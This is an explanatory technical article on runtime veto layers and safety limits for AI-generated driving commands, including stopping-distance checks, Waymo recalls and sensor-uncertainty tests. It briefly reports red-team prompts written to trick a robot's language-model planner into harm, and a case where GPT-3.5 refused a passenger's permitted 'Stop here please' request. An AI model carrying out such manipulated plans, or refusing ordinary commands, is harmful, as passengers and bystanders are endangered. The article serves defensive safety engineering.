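# Safety overrides and runtime veto layers for AI-generated driving commands, and how a vehicle should report refused commands

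## How an AI model's driving command reaches the brakes and steering

A veto layer in an automated vehicle is software or hardware between an AI model and the actuators (the parts that work the brakes, throttle and steering) that can stop or change the model's output. It acts on proposed commands, which are driving actions that the model has called for but the car has not yet carried out, from a steering value to "overtake the van". A refusal is a decision not to carry out a command as proposed. Engineers build veto layers because the models that now steer cars, or turn a passenger's speech into manoeuvres, learn from data instead of following written rules, and no test covers every driving situation.

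For example, an AI model might command a speed of 60 km/h while a car is travelling at 50 km/h, with a stopped obstacle 30 m ahead in the car's lane.

Whether any safety check intercepts an AI model's driving command depends on the command's form and on the data available at each stage between the model and the wheels.

### From the camera to the brake pedal

Cameras, often with radar or lidar (which measures distance by laser), supply the raw readings. A planner turns them into a trajectory, a path with a speed for each point. In Autoware, an open-source software stack for automated driving, the planner uses hand-written rules by default but can instead be a learned model, according to Autoware's *Planning component design*.

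Autoware's *Control component design* describes the remaining steps. A trajectory follower calculates the steering angle, speed and acceleration needed to keep the car on the trajectory. Its output goes to a "vehicle command gate", which selects one source (the trajectory follower, a remote or local operator, or the emergency system) and limits abnormal values such as a sudden steering change. An adapter then looks up the pedal position that produces the requested acceleration in that particular car, and the car's electronics apply it.

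The controller sends a command every 0.03 s, and each one replaces the last. The car responds much more slowly. The default settings in Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd* specification assume that the steering takes 0.24 s to start responding and another 0.27 s to close about two-thirds of the gap to its target. A single bad value therefore does little harm if the next is sound, but a bad value repeated for half a second will turn the wheels.

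Under the same specification, the vehicle makes an emergency stop if commands arrive too seldom for its current speed. A veto layer that drops a command must therefore send a substitute, called the fallback, unless its designer wants an emergency stop.

### The models that produce the commands

An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control values. Older systems chain together separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning. A vision-language-action model turns images and text into actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes its three usual parts: an encoder for the camera images, a large language model that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the commands. Some vision-language-action models are also end-to-end. The survey *Vision-Language-Action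 Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates these single-network models from "dual-system" designs, where a slow language model gives guidance and a faster planner drives.

The work is split because the models take time to run. *AutoE2E* (2026), from the Autoware Foundation's Robotaxi Working Group, reports that its open-source end-to-end model, which has no language part, needs 101 ms per run on a single workstation graphics card. Alpamayo 1.5, a far larger model that reasons in words, took roughly 800 ms on the same test data. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut Alpamayo 1.5's run time from 717 ms to 151 ms on one graphics card, with little loss of accuracy. Another vision-language-action model, *AUGUstus* (2026), produces a plan in 83 ms on a real vehicle, but only with its explanations switched off. An explanation of 166 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 4.5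 s.

Some research systems have hidden the gap by running the model on every second step of a simulation and repeating the old command in between. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) points out that half of the car's commands then don't use the newest camera image. It proposes pairing a large model, which updates a stored description of the scene a few times a second, with a small network, which combines that description with the current image in 32 ms. The small network still relies partly on outdated information. A veto layer should assume that any proposed command is based on a view of the road that is between a tenth of a second and most of a second old, and check the command against its own readings.

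Nobody can fully verify such a model before it drives. An engineer can check every case of a rule that compares a speed with a distance, because the rule has only two inputs. For a single decision, AutoE2E takes in six camera views at each of eight moments plus one sharper front view, a total of more than 13 million pixels. It processes them with trained weights that no one can read as rules. Hu and colleagues describe end-to-end models without language as largely "black boxes", and as fragile in rare situations that their training data barely cover. Vision-language-action models can output reasoning in words, but the AutoE2E group objects that researchers mostly assume, and seldom check, that this reasoning matches the action taken.

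Tests on recorded drives can also miss faults that appear when the model controls the car. On one set of recordings, the baseline version of AutoE2E predicted positions that differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.85 m over three seconds. When the working group let that version drive in a simulator, it hit nothing in five scenes but left the road in four of them, within 2.5 to 4.1 s of taking control. The group traced the fault to one of the model's inputs, the car's own recent turning. When a slight drift entered that history, the model continued the turn. The fault had little chance to show in recordings because their turning history always comes from a human who stayed on the road. Mathematical proof is not yet an alternative to such testing. Li, Yin and colleagues list certified robustness for whole trajectories as an open problem. This is roughly a guarantee that disturbed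 inputs cannot push the model into an unsafe path.

This is the argument for focusing assurance effort on a component small enough to verify. The classic example is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a capable but untrusted one when the system is at risk of violating a safety condition.

### Four kinds of command, and what a check can catch

**Actuator values** are the most direct kind of command: a steering angle, a throttle setting and a brake setting for this instant. A check at this level comes last, so a command from any source has to pass it. It can compare each value with the car's physical limits and with the previous value. But the values don't show why the car is turning, so the check can't distinguish a swerve around a child from a swerve off the road. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this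 problem in simulation, using a language-guided driving model with a runtime monitor. The monitor's rule against driving in the wrong direction never fired. Driving scores still fell when the monitor was combined with richer text descriptions of the scene, because the monitor's limits on control values cut evasive manoeuvres short.

**A planned path** gives a check more to work with, since it covers the next few seconds. The path may be a list of positions, or a series of values from which software can compute positions. AutoE2E puts out 64 pairs of acceleration $a$ and curvature $\kappa$ (how sharply the path bends), one for every 0.1 s, and a simple vehicle model converts them step by step:

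$$v_t = \max(v_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t,\ 0), \qquad \theta_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,\kappa_i\,\Delta t$$

$$x_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \cos\theta_i\,\Delta t, \qquad y_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \sin\theta_i\,\Delta t$$

Here $v$ is speed, $\theta$ is heading, $x$ and $y$ are distances forward and sideways, and $\Delta t$ is 0.1 s. A veto layer can do the same calculation to test whether the car would reach the obstacle, but it needs the obstacle's position, which many path checks don't have. Autoware's *Trajectory Checker* checks for invalid numbers, gaps between points, bends too sharp for the vehicle, abrupt changes of heading and excessive sideways acceleration. A smooth, straight path into the back of a parked lorry passes all of these checks, so a separate collision check has to catch it. A trajectory that fails a check may still go through. By default, Autoware's *Planning Validator* reports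 the fault but publishes the invalid trajectory unchanged.

**A named manoeuvre**, such as "change lane left" or "stop", is well suited to checks on traffic rules and road layout, for example whether there is a lane to the left or whether a solid line forbids the move. The command contains no positions or speeds, so a check can't establish that the gap in traffic is big enough until a planner has turned the manoeuvre into a path.

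**A translated request** starts as the words of a passenger or remote operator, which a language model converts into a manoeuvre, a setting or a piece of code. A check can confirm that the output is well formed and within bounds. It is much harder to test whether the output matches what the person meant, because a left turn in place of a right turn can be perfectly safe. Existing runtime safety methods work on distances and speeds, as Li, Zhang and colleagues note, and were not designed to detect a misread direction or a hallucinated object.

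In the running example, 60 km/h is well within the car's limits, so a check on actuator values alone would probably let the command through. A check on the path would catch it if the obstacle reading were reliable. A car that takes spoken requests needs checks at more than one level, because errors in a command's meaning show up at higher levels and physical errors show up at lower ones.

### Talk2Drive, from speech to driving code

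Talk2Drive is a research system that lets a person in the car change how it drives by talking to it. *LLM4AD* (2024), a paper by the system's developers, describes the version they fitted to a 2019 Lexus. Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes the request. GPT-4, running on remote servers, receives the text along with the weather, the traffic, the speed limit and a record of the user's earlier preferences. It returns a few lines of code that change settings in Autoware, the car's driving software, chiefly the target speed and how far ahead the steering controller aims. For example, it might respond to "Could you drive more conservatively?" by setting the target speed to 40 km/h.

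The code must pass two checks before the car executes it. The first rejects code in an invalid format. The second examines the values and blocks commands such as a speed above the road's limit or a move left from the leftmost lane. On a road with a 60 km/h limit, the command in the running example would pass the speed check whether or not anything stood in the lane. The developers deliberately leave obstacles to Autoware's own on-board controllers. They measured delays of 1.2 to 1.8 s for the language model, which they judge acceptable for a change of driving style but entirely unsuitable for emergency braking. Their simulator tests also supported this choice. Even the best version, GPT-4 with human feedback, had a collision rate of 0.9% on one benchmark, and they blame most failures on code that assesses the scene once and does not respond to later changes. In the system's intended role,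 its seven test drivers took over from it 56% to 100% less often than from a rule-based system that reacted to keywords.

An independent team, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), later wrote a safety argument for the design in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. A safety argument splits the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims that each need evidence. The team examined one hazard, steering that comes too late, and two causes: slow responses and a language model that departs from what the human intends. For evidence, they ran the public code with 30 spoken commands, ten each for highway, intersection and parking, on four language models.

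The quickest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 s on average from speech to command. GPT-5.2 took 3.1 s and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7 s. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 50 m in 1.8 s and about 100 m in 3.7 s. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons at length before it answers, once took 105 s. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures will become outdated. The gap between typical and worst-case times matters more to a designer, because a safety limit has to hold for the slowest answer.

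The other faults are specific to language models. When a passenger said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The refusal came from the model itself, as when a chatbot declines an improper request, and not from a veto layer. The car got no command to stop. "Slow down and move to the right lane" reached Claude Opus 4.5 as an empty transcript, and the model issued a lane change to the left. In the GPT-5.2 run, Whisper transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event", one of the parking requests, into Welsh, and the system issued its "exit" command anyway. Talk2Drive's format check would pass the last two commands because both are valid. A rule that blocks any action on an empty or garbled transcript would be easy to add, and would have stopped the wrong lane change.

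All four models answered "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left, but so did the simple keyword rule that Feakins and colleagues used for comparison. The fault may therefore lie in how Talk2Drive's highway script treats speeding up, not in the models. The models' agreement with the rule ranged from 57% to 70%, but this does not measure accuracy because the rule itself may be wrong. Feakins and colleagues present their 30 commands as proof that such faults occur and do not estimate how often. They also leave part of their argument unresolved, because it remains unclear how a safety monitor for such a system would work.

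### Who is responsible for the driving

In the Talk2Drive trials, a person always sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Other cars have no such person, which changes who needs to be told when a command is refused. The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and three arrangements on that scale matter for reporting refusals.

At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises constantly and remains responsible for the driving. The driver needs to know immediately about a refusal that calls for action, and may otherwise press the accelerator to get the speed the car has just refused. At level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the person may look away but must resume control after a takeover request. A refusal then matters to that person mainly when the system can no longer continue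 by itself. At level 4, the car needs no driver within its permitted area. If it cannot continue safely, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, without help from anyone on board. A passenger may want to know why the car refused a request for more speed, but a report that the car is stuck should go to the company running the service or its remote operator. Legal liability after a crash is a separate matter and varies by country.

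## Setting the limits that every command must meet

A veto layer can refuse a command only for breaking a defined limit. A car needs six kinds of limits, which cover the actuators and passenger comfort, the distance to obstacles, the rules of the road, the area where the car may drive, the purpose of the trip, and agreement between the command and the model's description of its action. Engineers can settle the first two with arithmetic. The other four depend, to varying degrees, on reading a situation correctly, and there is much less evidence that software can check them.

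### Actuator and comfort limits

Limits on the car itself cap the steering angle, throttle and braking, and how quickly each may change. Some caps should depend on speed. Sideways acceleration equals speed squared times curvature, so under a cap of 3 m/s² a car can follow a bend with a 64 m radius at 50 km/h but needs a radius of at least 93 m at 60 km/h. A single steering cap for all speeds would be too loose on a fast road or too tight in a car park.

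Comfort limits need to stay separate from physical ones because they should not apply when the car is about to hit something. Suppose passengers dislike braking harder than 3 m/s² and the brakes can reach 6 m/s². At 50 km/h, keeping to the comfort limit in an emergency would double the braking distance from 16 m to 32 m. Limiting how fast the braking builds up also lengthens the stopping distance. If braking may increase by only 10 m/s² each second, the car takes 0.6 s to reach 6 m/s² and travels about 4 m further before it stops.

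*Causal Scene Narration* reports experiments in which fixed caps may have made driving worse. The caps limited steering to 80% of its range and throttle to 90% at every step. With the driving model's usual text input, the caps made little difference to the average driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. It was 32.5 without them and 33.2 with them. With richer scene descriptions, the score fell from 40.5 to 35.7 when the same caps were applied. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to truncated swerves. That is plausible, but the confidence intervals of the last two scores overlap slightly, and a run with the caps switched off would test the explanation directly. In a vehicle's logs, this fault would appear as steering values exactly at the cap during an evasive manoeuvre.

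### Stopping distance

The most important limit is that the car must always be able to stop before it reaches whatever is in front of it. A car at speed $v$ carries on for a delay $t$ before the brakes bite, and covers $vt$ in that time. It then slows at a steady rate $b$. It stops after $v/b$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the braking itself takes $v^2/2b$. With a safety margin $m$, the distance needed is

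$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} + m$$

The running example uses a delay of 0.3 s, braking of 6 m/s² and a margin of 2 m. The sensors put the stopped obstacle 30 m ahead, and the veto layer subtracts 1.5 m for sensor error and the age of the reading, which leaves 28.5 m. A command to hold 50 km/h passes because it requires 22.2 m, but a command to accelerate to 60 km/h fails because it requires 30.1 m.

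The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Needed at 50 km/h | Needed at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 22.2 m | 30.1 m |
| Delay of 0.8 s instead of 0.3 s | 29.2 m | 38.5 m |
| Braking of 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² | 30.3 m | 41.7 m |

With 28.5 m available, only the first figure passes. On a wet road that allows braking of just 4 m/s², the car should already be slowing down. Using a fixed braking rate measured on dry tarmac is therefore dangerous, and the veto layer should lower the rate when the road is wet or icy. The delay runs from the veto layer's decision to the moment the brakes take effect. It excludes the model's processing time because the veto layer can brake without waiting for the model.

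A command that passes the check can also become unsafe quickly. Holding 50 km/h leaves 6.3 m to spare, which the car covers in 0.45 s, or about 15 control cycles of 0.03 s each. The veto layer therefore has to repeat the check on every cycle. If it checked only when a large model produced a new plan, about every 0.7 s, it could miss the last moment when the car can still brake in time.

Designers must also decide whether to test a command's target speed or only the car's state one cycle later. The 30.1 m figure tests the target speed, but it understates the distance needed because it assumes the car reaches 60 km/h at once. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², reaching that speed would take 1.4 s and 21 m of road, leaving about 7 m in which to stop. A layer that tests only the next cycle would let the car accelerate for about 0.3 s, until the distance needed equalled the distance left, and would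 then have to brake at the full 6 m/s². Both tests avoid the collision in theory, but a layer that tests the target speed refuses the command earlier, intervenes more gently, and leaves more room for a wrong assumption.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and time to collision

The stopping-distance formula treats the obstacle as stationary. Behind a moving car it demands too much space, since the car in front also needs some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, handles this case. Its longitudinal rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling the same way in one lane:

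$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must respond by braking.

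For a stopped obstacle the last term is zero, and with $a = 0$ the rule reduces to the stopping distance without the margin. Allowing for acceleration of 2 m/s² during the delay raises that distance in the running example from 20.2 m to 21.8 m. The extra 1.6 m covers the case where the model is still commanding acceleration when the veto layer intervenes.

The rule's weak point is $b_{\max}$, the maximum braking of the car ahead, because it is an assumption about another vehicle. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, the rear car needs a gap of 5.7 m when the front car can brake at up to 6 m/s², and 9.7 m when it can brake at up to 8 m/s². A low value lets the car keep up with dense traffic but relies on the vehicle ahead having ordinary brakes. No value covers a vehicle that hits a wall and stops almost instantly. The proof holds only for cars that behave as assumed, so the safety case for the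 veto layer must justify the assumed values as well as the algebra.

Time to collision, a simpler measure, is the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. With 28.5 m clear, it is 2.05 s at 50 km/h and 1.71 s at 60 km/h. A common threshold of 2.0 s would therefore give the same two results as the stopping distance, but only because of the speeds chosen. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and time to collision does not account for this. With the example's brakes, a 2.0 s threshold requires a gap of 11.1 m at 20 km/h, where the car needs 6.2 m to stop, and 55.6 m at 100 km/h, where it needs 74.6 m. Above about 69 km/h, the threshold comes too late. It also fails to detect tailgating, because two cars 3 m apart at equal speed have no closing speed and so their time to collision is infinite.

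Li and colleagues tested a monitor that braked hard whenever time to collision fell below 2.0 s. The driving score dropped from 32.5 to 22.0, the worst of their ten set-ups, and infraction penalties also rose. The car kept stopping and restarting unnecessarily until the simulator classified it as blocked. The threshold is too strict at low speed, which may be part of the cause, though they do not break the results down by speed. Time to collision is useful as an early warning, but stopping distance is a better test for refusing a command, with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rule for moving traffic.

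### Turning written road rules into logic

Some road rules, such as speed limits, are already numbers, but a rule like "do not block the junction" has to be turned into a condition that software can evaluate. RoboGuard, a safety layer for robots that take instructions through a language model, automates this step. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested it on a small wheeled robot, not a car, but the method would suit driving commands given as named manoeuvres or spoken requests.

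The safety check works in two stages. First, a language model receives the written rules and a map of nearby objects and places. It reasons about each rule in turn and writes a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. If a person is nearby, "do not physically harm anyone" becomes `G(!goto(person_1))`, where `G` means "always" and `!` means "not", so the robot must never drive to that person. The model does this separately from the user's request, which makes it harder for a user to weaken a rule through the wording of a request. In the second stage, ordinary software converts the formulas into a small state machine and checks the proposed plan against it step by step. The plan passes only if the machine ends in a safe state.

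Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with prompts written to trick the robot's planner into causing harm. In simulation, RoboGuard cut the share of successful attacks from 92.3% to 2.3% and still allowed all the harmless tasks. The second stage enforces whatever formulas it receives, so the result depends on their quality. When the language model wrote the formulas without reasoning first, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In one example, the formulas written without reasoning left out the person, a missed hazard, and banned the robot from a doorway that it only had to keep clear, which would cause false refusals.

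Even the better formula in that example, `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`, doesn't match the model's reasoning that the robot must leave the doorway immediately. `F` means "eventually", so a robot that blocked the doorway for an hour would still comply. Driving rules need deadlines, which a related notation, signal temporal logic, can express. Li and colleagues used it for a rule against getting stuck, which requires the car to exceed 0.1 m/s within about 1.5 s if the throttle is above 20%. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that their logic may not suit systems whose safety depends on continuous motion, and a car is one of these. It makes sense to use such formulas for questions like "may the car change lane here?" and to leave distances to the arithmetic.

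Traffic law changes slowly, so a language model could draft the formulas and engineers could check each one for translation errors before the car drives.

### When the rule no longer applies

A correct formula still gives the wrong answer when something at the scene has suspended the rule. On November 19, 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls involving such situations. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they appear to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Both faults lay in Waymo's driving system as a whole, but a veto layer that enforces road rules would face the same situations.

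The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lists the freeway recall as 26E086. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes in eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the risk. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed off with cones. There were no injuries or collisions. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. No sign or map shows a rolling roadblock, which Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* as a temporary speed limit that the police invent on the spot.

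An exception therefore has to be defined as fully as the rule itself. The engineer has to write down what evidence starts it and what evidence ends it, and the second is easy to neglect. In the hand-signal recall, cars stopped for an officer but then failed to stay stopped. Such a fault can occur if the car checks afresh on every cycle whether someone is signalling "stop", because the answer changes as soon as the officer lowers an arm or a van blocks the view. A safer design keeps the car stopped until it sees a clear signal to go. Waymo had faced a similar problem a year earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

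Exceptions that forbid something should need less evidence than ones that permit something. If the car wrongly concludes that cones close a lane, it usually loses some time, although a needless stop on a freeway is dangerous. If it wrongly concludes that it may pass a red light, it can cause a crash. Hogan raises the case of a person who waves the car through a red light and turns out not to be a police officer. A veto layer could accept "stop" from almost anyone at the roadside, but "go" only from someone it can identify with high confidence.

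Limits can also conflict, so the designer has to rank them in advance. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers an earlier recall, states that Waymo cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because the software wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Ranking collision avoidance above road rules gives a bad result if the software classes a construction zone as a road rule, because people work there. The veto layer should treat the zone as an obstacle, with the same priority as a stopped car.

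### The permitted area

Developers approve an automated car only for certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day, which engineers call its operational design domain. Under a limit on the permitted area, the car refuses any command that would take it outside that area. For roads, the car checks a map, so this limit is far easier to verify than a rule that depends on recognising traffic cones.

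Waymo resorted to this kind of limit when it stopped offering freeway trips nationwide, after California had banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The state cited an "imminent hazard" from repeated incursions into active construction zones. Rivers reports that removing freeway trips is also the recall's remedy for now, until the company trusts its cars around closed lanes. The November 6 software update was meant to improve how the cars handled freeways, but it did not prevent three further incidents. Keeping the cars off freeways is a much cruder way to prevent such incidents, and it makes trips slower.

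The veto layer has to apply each limit before the car reaches it. If the car is not allowed to use freeways, the veto layer should refuse the turn onto the entry ramp, because a car already on the ramp has no good option left. If the car is not allowed to drive in thick fog, the limit has to trigger while the car can still see well enough to reach a safe place to stop.

The boundary needs exceptions. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do when a police diversion leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed. The car breaks a limit whether it follows the officer or the map. The designer could give the officer's directions priority, or have the car stop and ask a remote operator, but the written limits should specify which, because otherwise the outcome will depend on which check runs last.

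### The purpose of the trip

A command can meet every limit described so far and still make the trip fail, for instance by taking the car past a stop where a passenger is waiting. Tsai and Hariri built a check for this and tested it in a highway simulator (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They define a trip by the checkpoints it must pass, its destination, the zones it must avoid and a budget such as fuel. For each proposed command, their monitor predicts the car's position and progress through the trip several steps ahead. It refuses the command if any predicted step brings the car too close to a collision or the road edge, or makes the trip impossible to complete.

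They then planted faults in the commands, so that the planner skipped checkpoints, crossed forbidden zones or wasted the budget, and ran 108 faulty trips with each method. The share of trips that succeeded rose from 44% with no check to 73% with the new monitor, and entries into forbidden zones fell by about half. Checks limited to collisions and similar dangers detected none of the planted faults.

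The test guaranteed that zero, because those checks receive no information about checkpoints, zones or budget. A more telling comparison, with a monitor that had the mission information but checked only the present moment, shows that looking ahead made the difference. That monitor's fault detection rate was 41%, but success stayed at 44% because it usually reacted too late to save the trip. It also triggered about 30 fallbacks per trip, against about 5 for the predictive monitor. A small trial with a learned driving policy in place of the rule-based planner gave a similar result, with success rising from 28% to 75% over 36 trips per method.

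How far ahead to look is less clear. Tsai and Hariri varied the number of predicted steps, and measured false refusals separately on trips without planted faults:

| Steps predicted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trips, with faults | 52% | 54% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| False refusals, without faults | 1% | 2% | 8% | 11% | 2% |

False refusals increase as the prediction lengthens to six steps, then drop to 2% at eight, even though a longer prediction has more chances to be wrong. Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps as the best compromise, but in these figures eight steps had a slightly higher success rate and a much lower rate of false refusals. The drop may be due to chance. The success rates on the fault-free trips are all multiples of one sixth, so each setting probably had only six trips. A developer should repeat this measurement on a much larger sample before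 choosing a value.

The monitor also failed to prevent failure in 30 of the faulty trips. In all 30, it had triggered a fallback that proved insufficient, often in dense traffic. A fallback that slows the car and keeps it in its lane cannot correct a missed turn. When the vehicle refuses a command because it does not serve the trip's purpose, the planner should therefore find a new route while the car drives on normally. Such a refusal should never override the limit on stopping distance.

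### Agreement between the command and the stated intention

The last limit compares the car's next action with the instruction given to the model, or with the model's description of what it is doing. It targets mismatches such as Talk2Drive's lane changes in response to "Please speed up", which could pass every other check if the lane were free.

Li and colleagues' direction rule, for example, checks that the planned path turns the way the route requires. It calculates the bearing from the car to the last point of the path. If the route requires a left turn, that point must lie more than 20° to the left, or the same angle to the right for a right turn. The rule applies only on the approach to a junction, because once the car is turning, the rest of the path lies almost straight ahead and the rule would refuse good turns.

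Neither this rule nor the one against getting stuck fired in 96 logged simulator runs. The rules therefore caused no false refusals, but the runs don't show whether either one would catch a real error. Planting wrong-way paths, as Tsai and Hariri planted mission faults, would test that.

Comparing the path with the model's text is harder because software has to extract a manoeuvre from free text, and if the two disagree, the error may be in the text. A mismatch is a good reason to slow down or request a new plan, but not to cancel a swerve that passes the distance check. Agreement is also weak evidence of safety. In the running example, the model's text could describe accelerating to 60 km/h and the path could match it, even with a stopped obstacle 30 m ahead.

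## Checking the command against sensor readings

The stopping-distance limit protects the car only if the veto layer has the right distance to the obstacle. Every sensor reading is slightly old and slightly wrong, so the layer first confirms that the readings are recent, compares the sensors with each other, and attaches an error bound. It then tests the command against the worst case within that bound and returns a decision before the command expires.

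### Old readings and conflicting ones

Each reading needs a time stamp from when it was measured, on a clock that the sensor and the veto layer share. A time stamp from when it arrived would hide any delay in between.

Suppose a busy network delays the reading in the running example by 0.5 s more than the 1.5 m allowance for error and age covers. At 50 km/h the car travels another 6.9 m in that time, which cuts the usable clearance from 28.5 m to 21.6 m. Even a command to hold 50 km/h now fails the check, because it needs 22.2 m. A layer that ignored the delay would pass that command, calculating 6.3 m of spare clearance.

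The layer can correct for the car's own movement, which the wheel sensors record, but it has much less information about how other road users moved in the meantime. If the obstacle were a car approaching at 50 km/h, it would travel 13.9 m during the same delay, and the reading would not show this. The layer therefore needs a maximum age for readings as well as a correction, and should treat any older reading as missing.

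Out-of-date information can pass through several checks undetected. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose old map shows a clear aisle. The model proposes a shortcut through the aisle. A check on the instruction finds nothing harmful in "move to the target pallet", and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid. Based on such cases, Or, who heads a company called STATE16, argues for an independent check on the evidence before any check on the action.

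When two sensors disagree about a distance, the layer should normally use the shorter reading. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Perception Simplex* that underestimating the distance to an obstacle slows the car, while overestimating it makes every decision that relies on the reading unsafe. No detector avoids overestimates entirely, so they call for a strict upper bound on this error, and for safety calculations that assume the error is always at that bound. A sensor that is usually right to within 0.3 m but occasionally out by 3 m therefore needs a 3 m allowance, not one based on its average error, unless another sensor can catch the bad readings. The drawback of using the shorter distance is that one false echo can cause an unnecessary stop, which is also risky.

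### The worst-case test

Or writes the test for a command as a search for the worst violation that the evidence leaves possible:

$$q(a) = \max_{s \in U}\; \max_{k}\; c_k(a, s), \qquad \text{permit } a \text{ only if } q(a) \le 0$$

Here $a$ is the proposed command, $s$ is one possible state of the car and its surroundings, and $U$ is the set of all states that fit the readings and their error bounds. Each $c_k$ corresponds to one limit and is positive when the command breaks that limit, and zero or negative otherwise. The inner maximum is the largest $c_k$ in a given state, and the outer maximum is the largest of these values across all states in $U$. So $q(a)$ is positive if the command breaks any limit in any state the car might be in.

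For the stopping-distance limit, $c$ is the distance needed minus the gap, and the worst state in $U$ is the one with the smallest gap:

| Command and reading | Distance needed | Smallest possible gap | $q$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 50 km/h, normal reading | 22.2 m | 28.5 m | −6.3 m | Permit |
| Accelerate to 60 km/h, normal reading | 30.1 m | 28.5 m | +1.6 m | Refuse |
| Hold 50 km/h, reading 0.5 s late | 22.2 m | 21.6 m | +0.6 m | Refuse |

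Without the error bound, the check would use the raw reading of 30 m. The command to accelerate would then fail by only 0.1 m, and a reading 20 cm too long would let it through.

The bound $U$ has to change with conditions. If it is too small, it may leave out the true state, and the test then proves nothing. If it is too large, the layer refuses almost every command. When the bound is too small, the logs show later, better readings that fall outside the range the layer had allowed.

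### Answering before the command expires

The veto layer must answer within the 0.03 s control cycle, because after that the controller has already replaced the command. If the layer doesn't answer in time, the command should count as refused. Otherwise, a crash in the layer's software would let every command through.

A planned path lasts longer than a single command, but its approval also goes out of date. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that checks and repairs the output of driving models, runs its full check when it selects a recovery path. While the car follows the path, the system applies separate checks to new observations and can interrupt the manoeuvre if it stalls or a new hazard appears. These later checks are specific to the manoeuvre, which saves time over repeating the full check, but a developer has to show that they cover whatever can change on the road during the few seconds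 the path lasts.

### Errors that the check shares with the model

A veto layer often gets its information about the road from the system it has to check. If the driving model misses a stopped obstacle and the layer relies on the model's list of detected objects, the layer treats the road as empty and permits 60 km/h, so the car crashes even though the layer's arithmetic is correct. An outdated map or a muddy camera lens can also cause the same error in both systems.

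Missed objects are a well-documented danger. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three of them, the automation did not detect an object in the vehicle's path (a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash barrier, respectively). In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The researchers caution that these lapses did not necessarily cause the crashes.

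The classic Simplex architecture doesn't solve this problem. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that it provides a trusted substitute only for the controller, and both controllers rely on the same interpretation of the sensor data. The overlap is even greater when one network both proposes and scores an action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of models that predict the results of actions, that shared data and internal representations can make both functions fail together.

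Running the veto layer on a separate computer is the most limited remedy. The layer keeps working when the main computer crashes or slows down, but the separate computer passes on any error in the data it receives. A separate sensor adds new information if it is of a different kind. Low sun can dazzle two identical cameras at once, but a lidar supplies its own light. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists redundancy, diversity and separation as distinct features of fault-tolerant hardware.

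A simpler obstacle detector addresses the learned network's mistakes, even if it uses the same lidar. Depth Clustering, the detector that Bansal and colleagues analysed, uses geometry. A lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams, and for each direction the software starts with the lowest beam and calculates the slope from one reflection to the next. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. Where it changes by more than a threshold, set at 10° in their analysis, the software marks the start of an obstacle. It doesn't try to identify the object, because the car has to avoid hitting it whatever it is.

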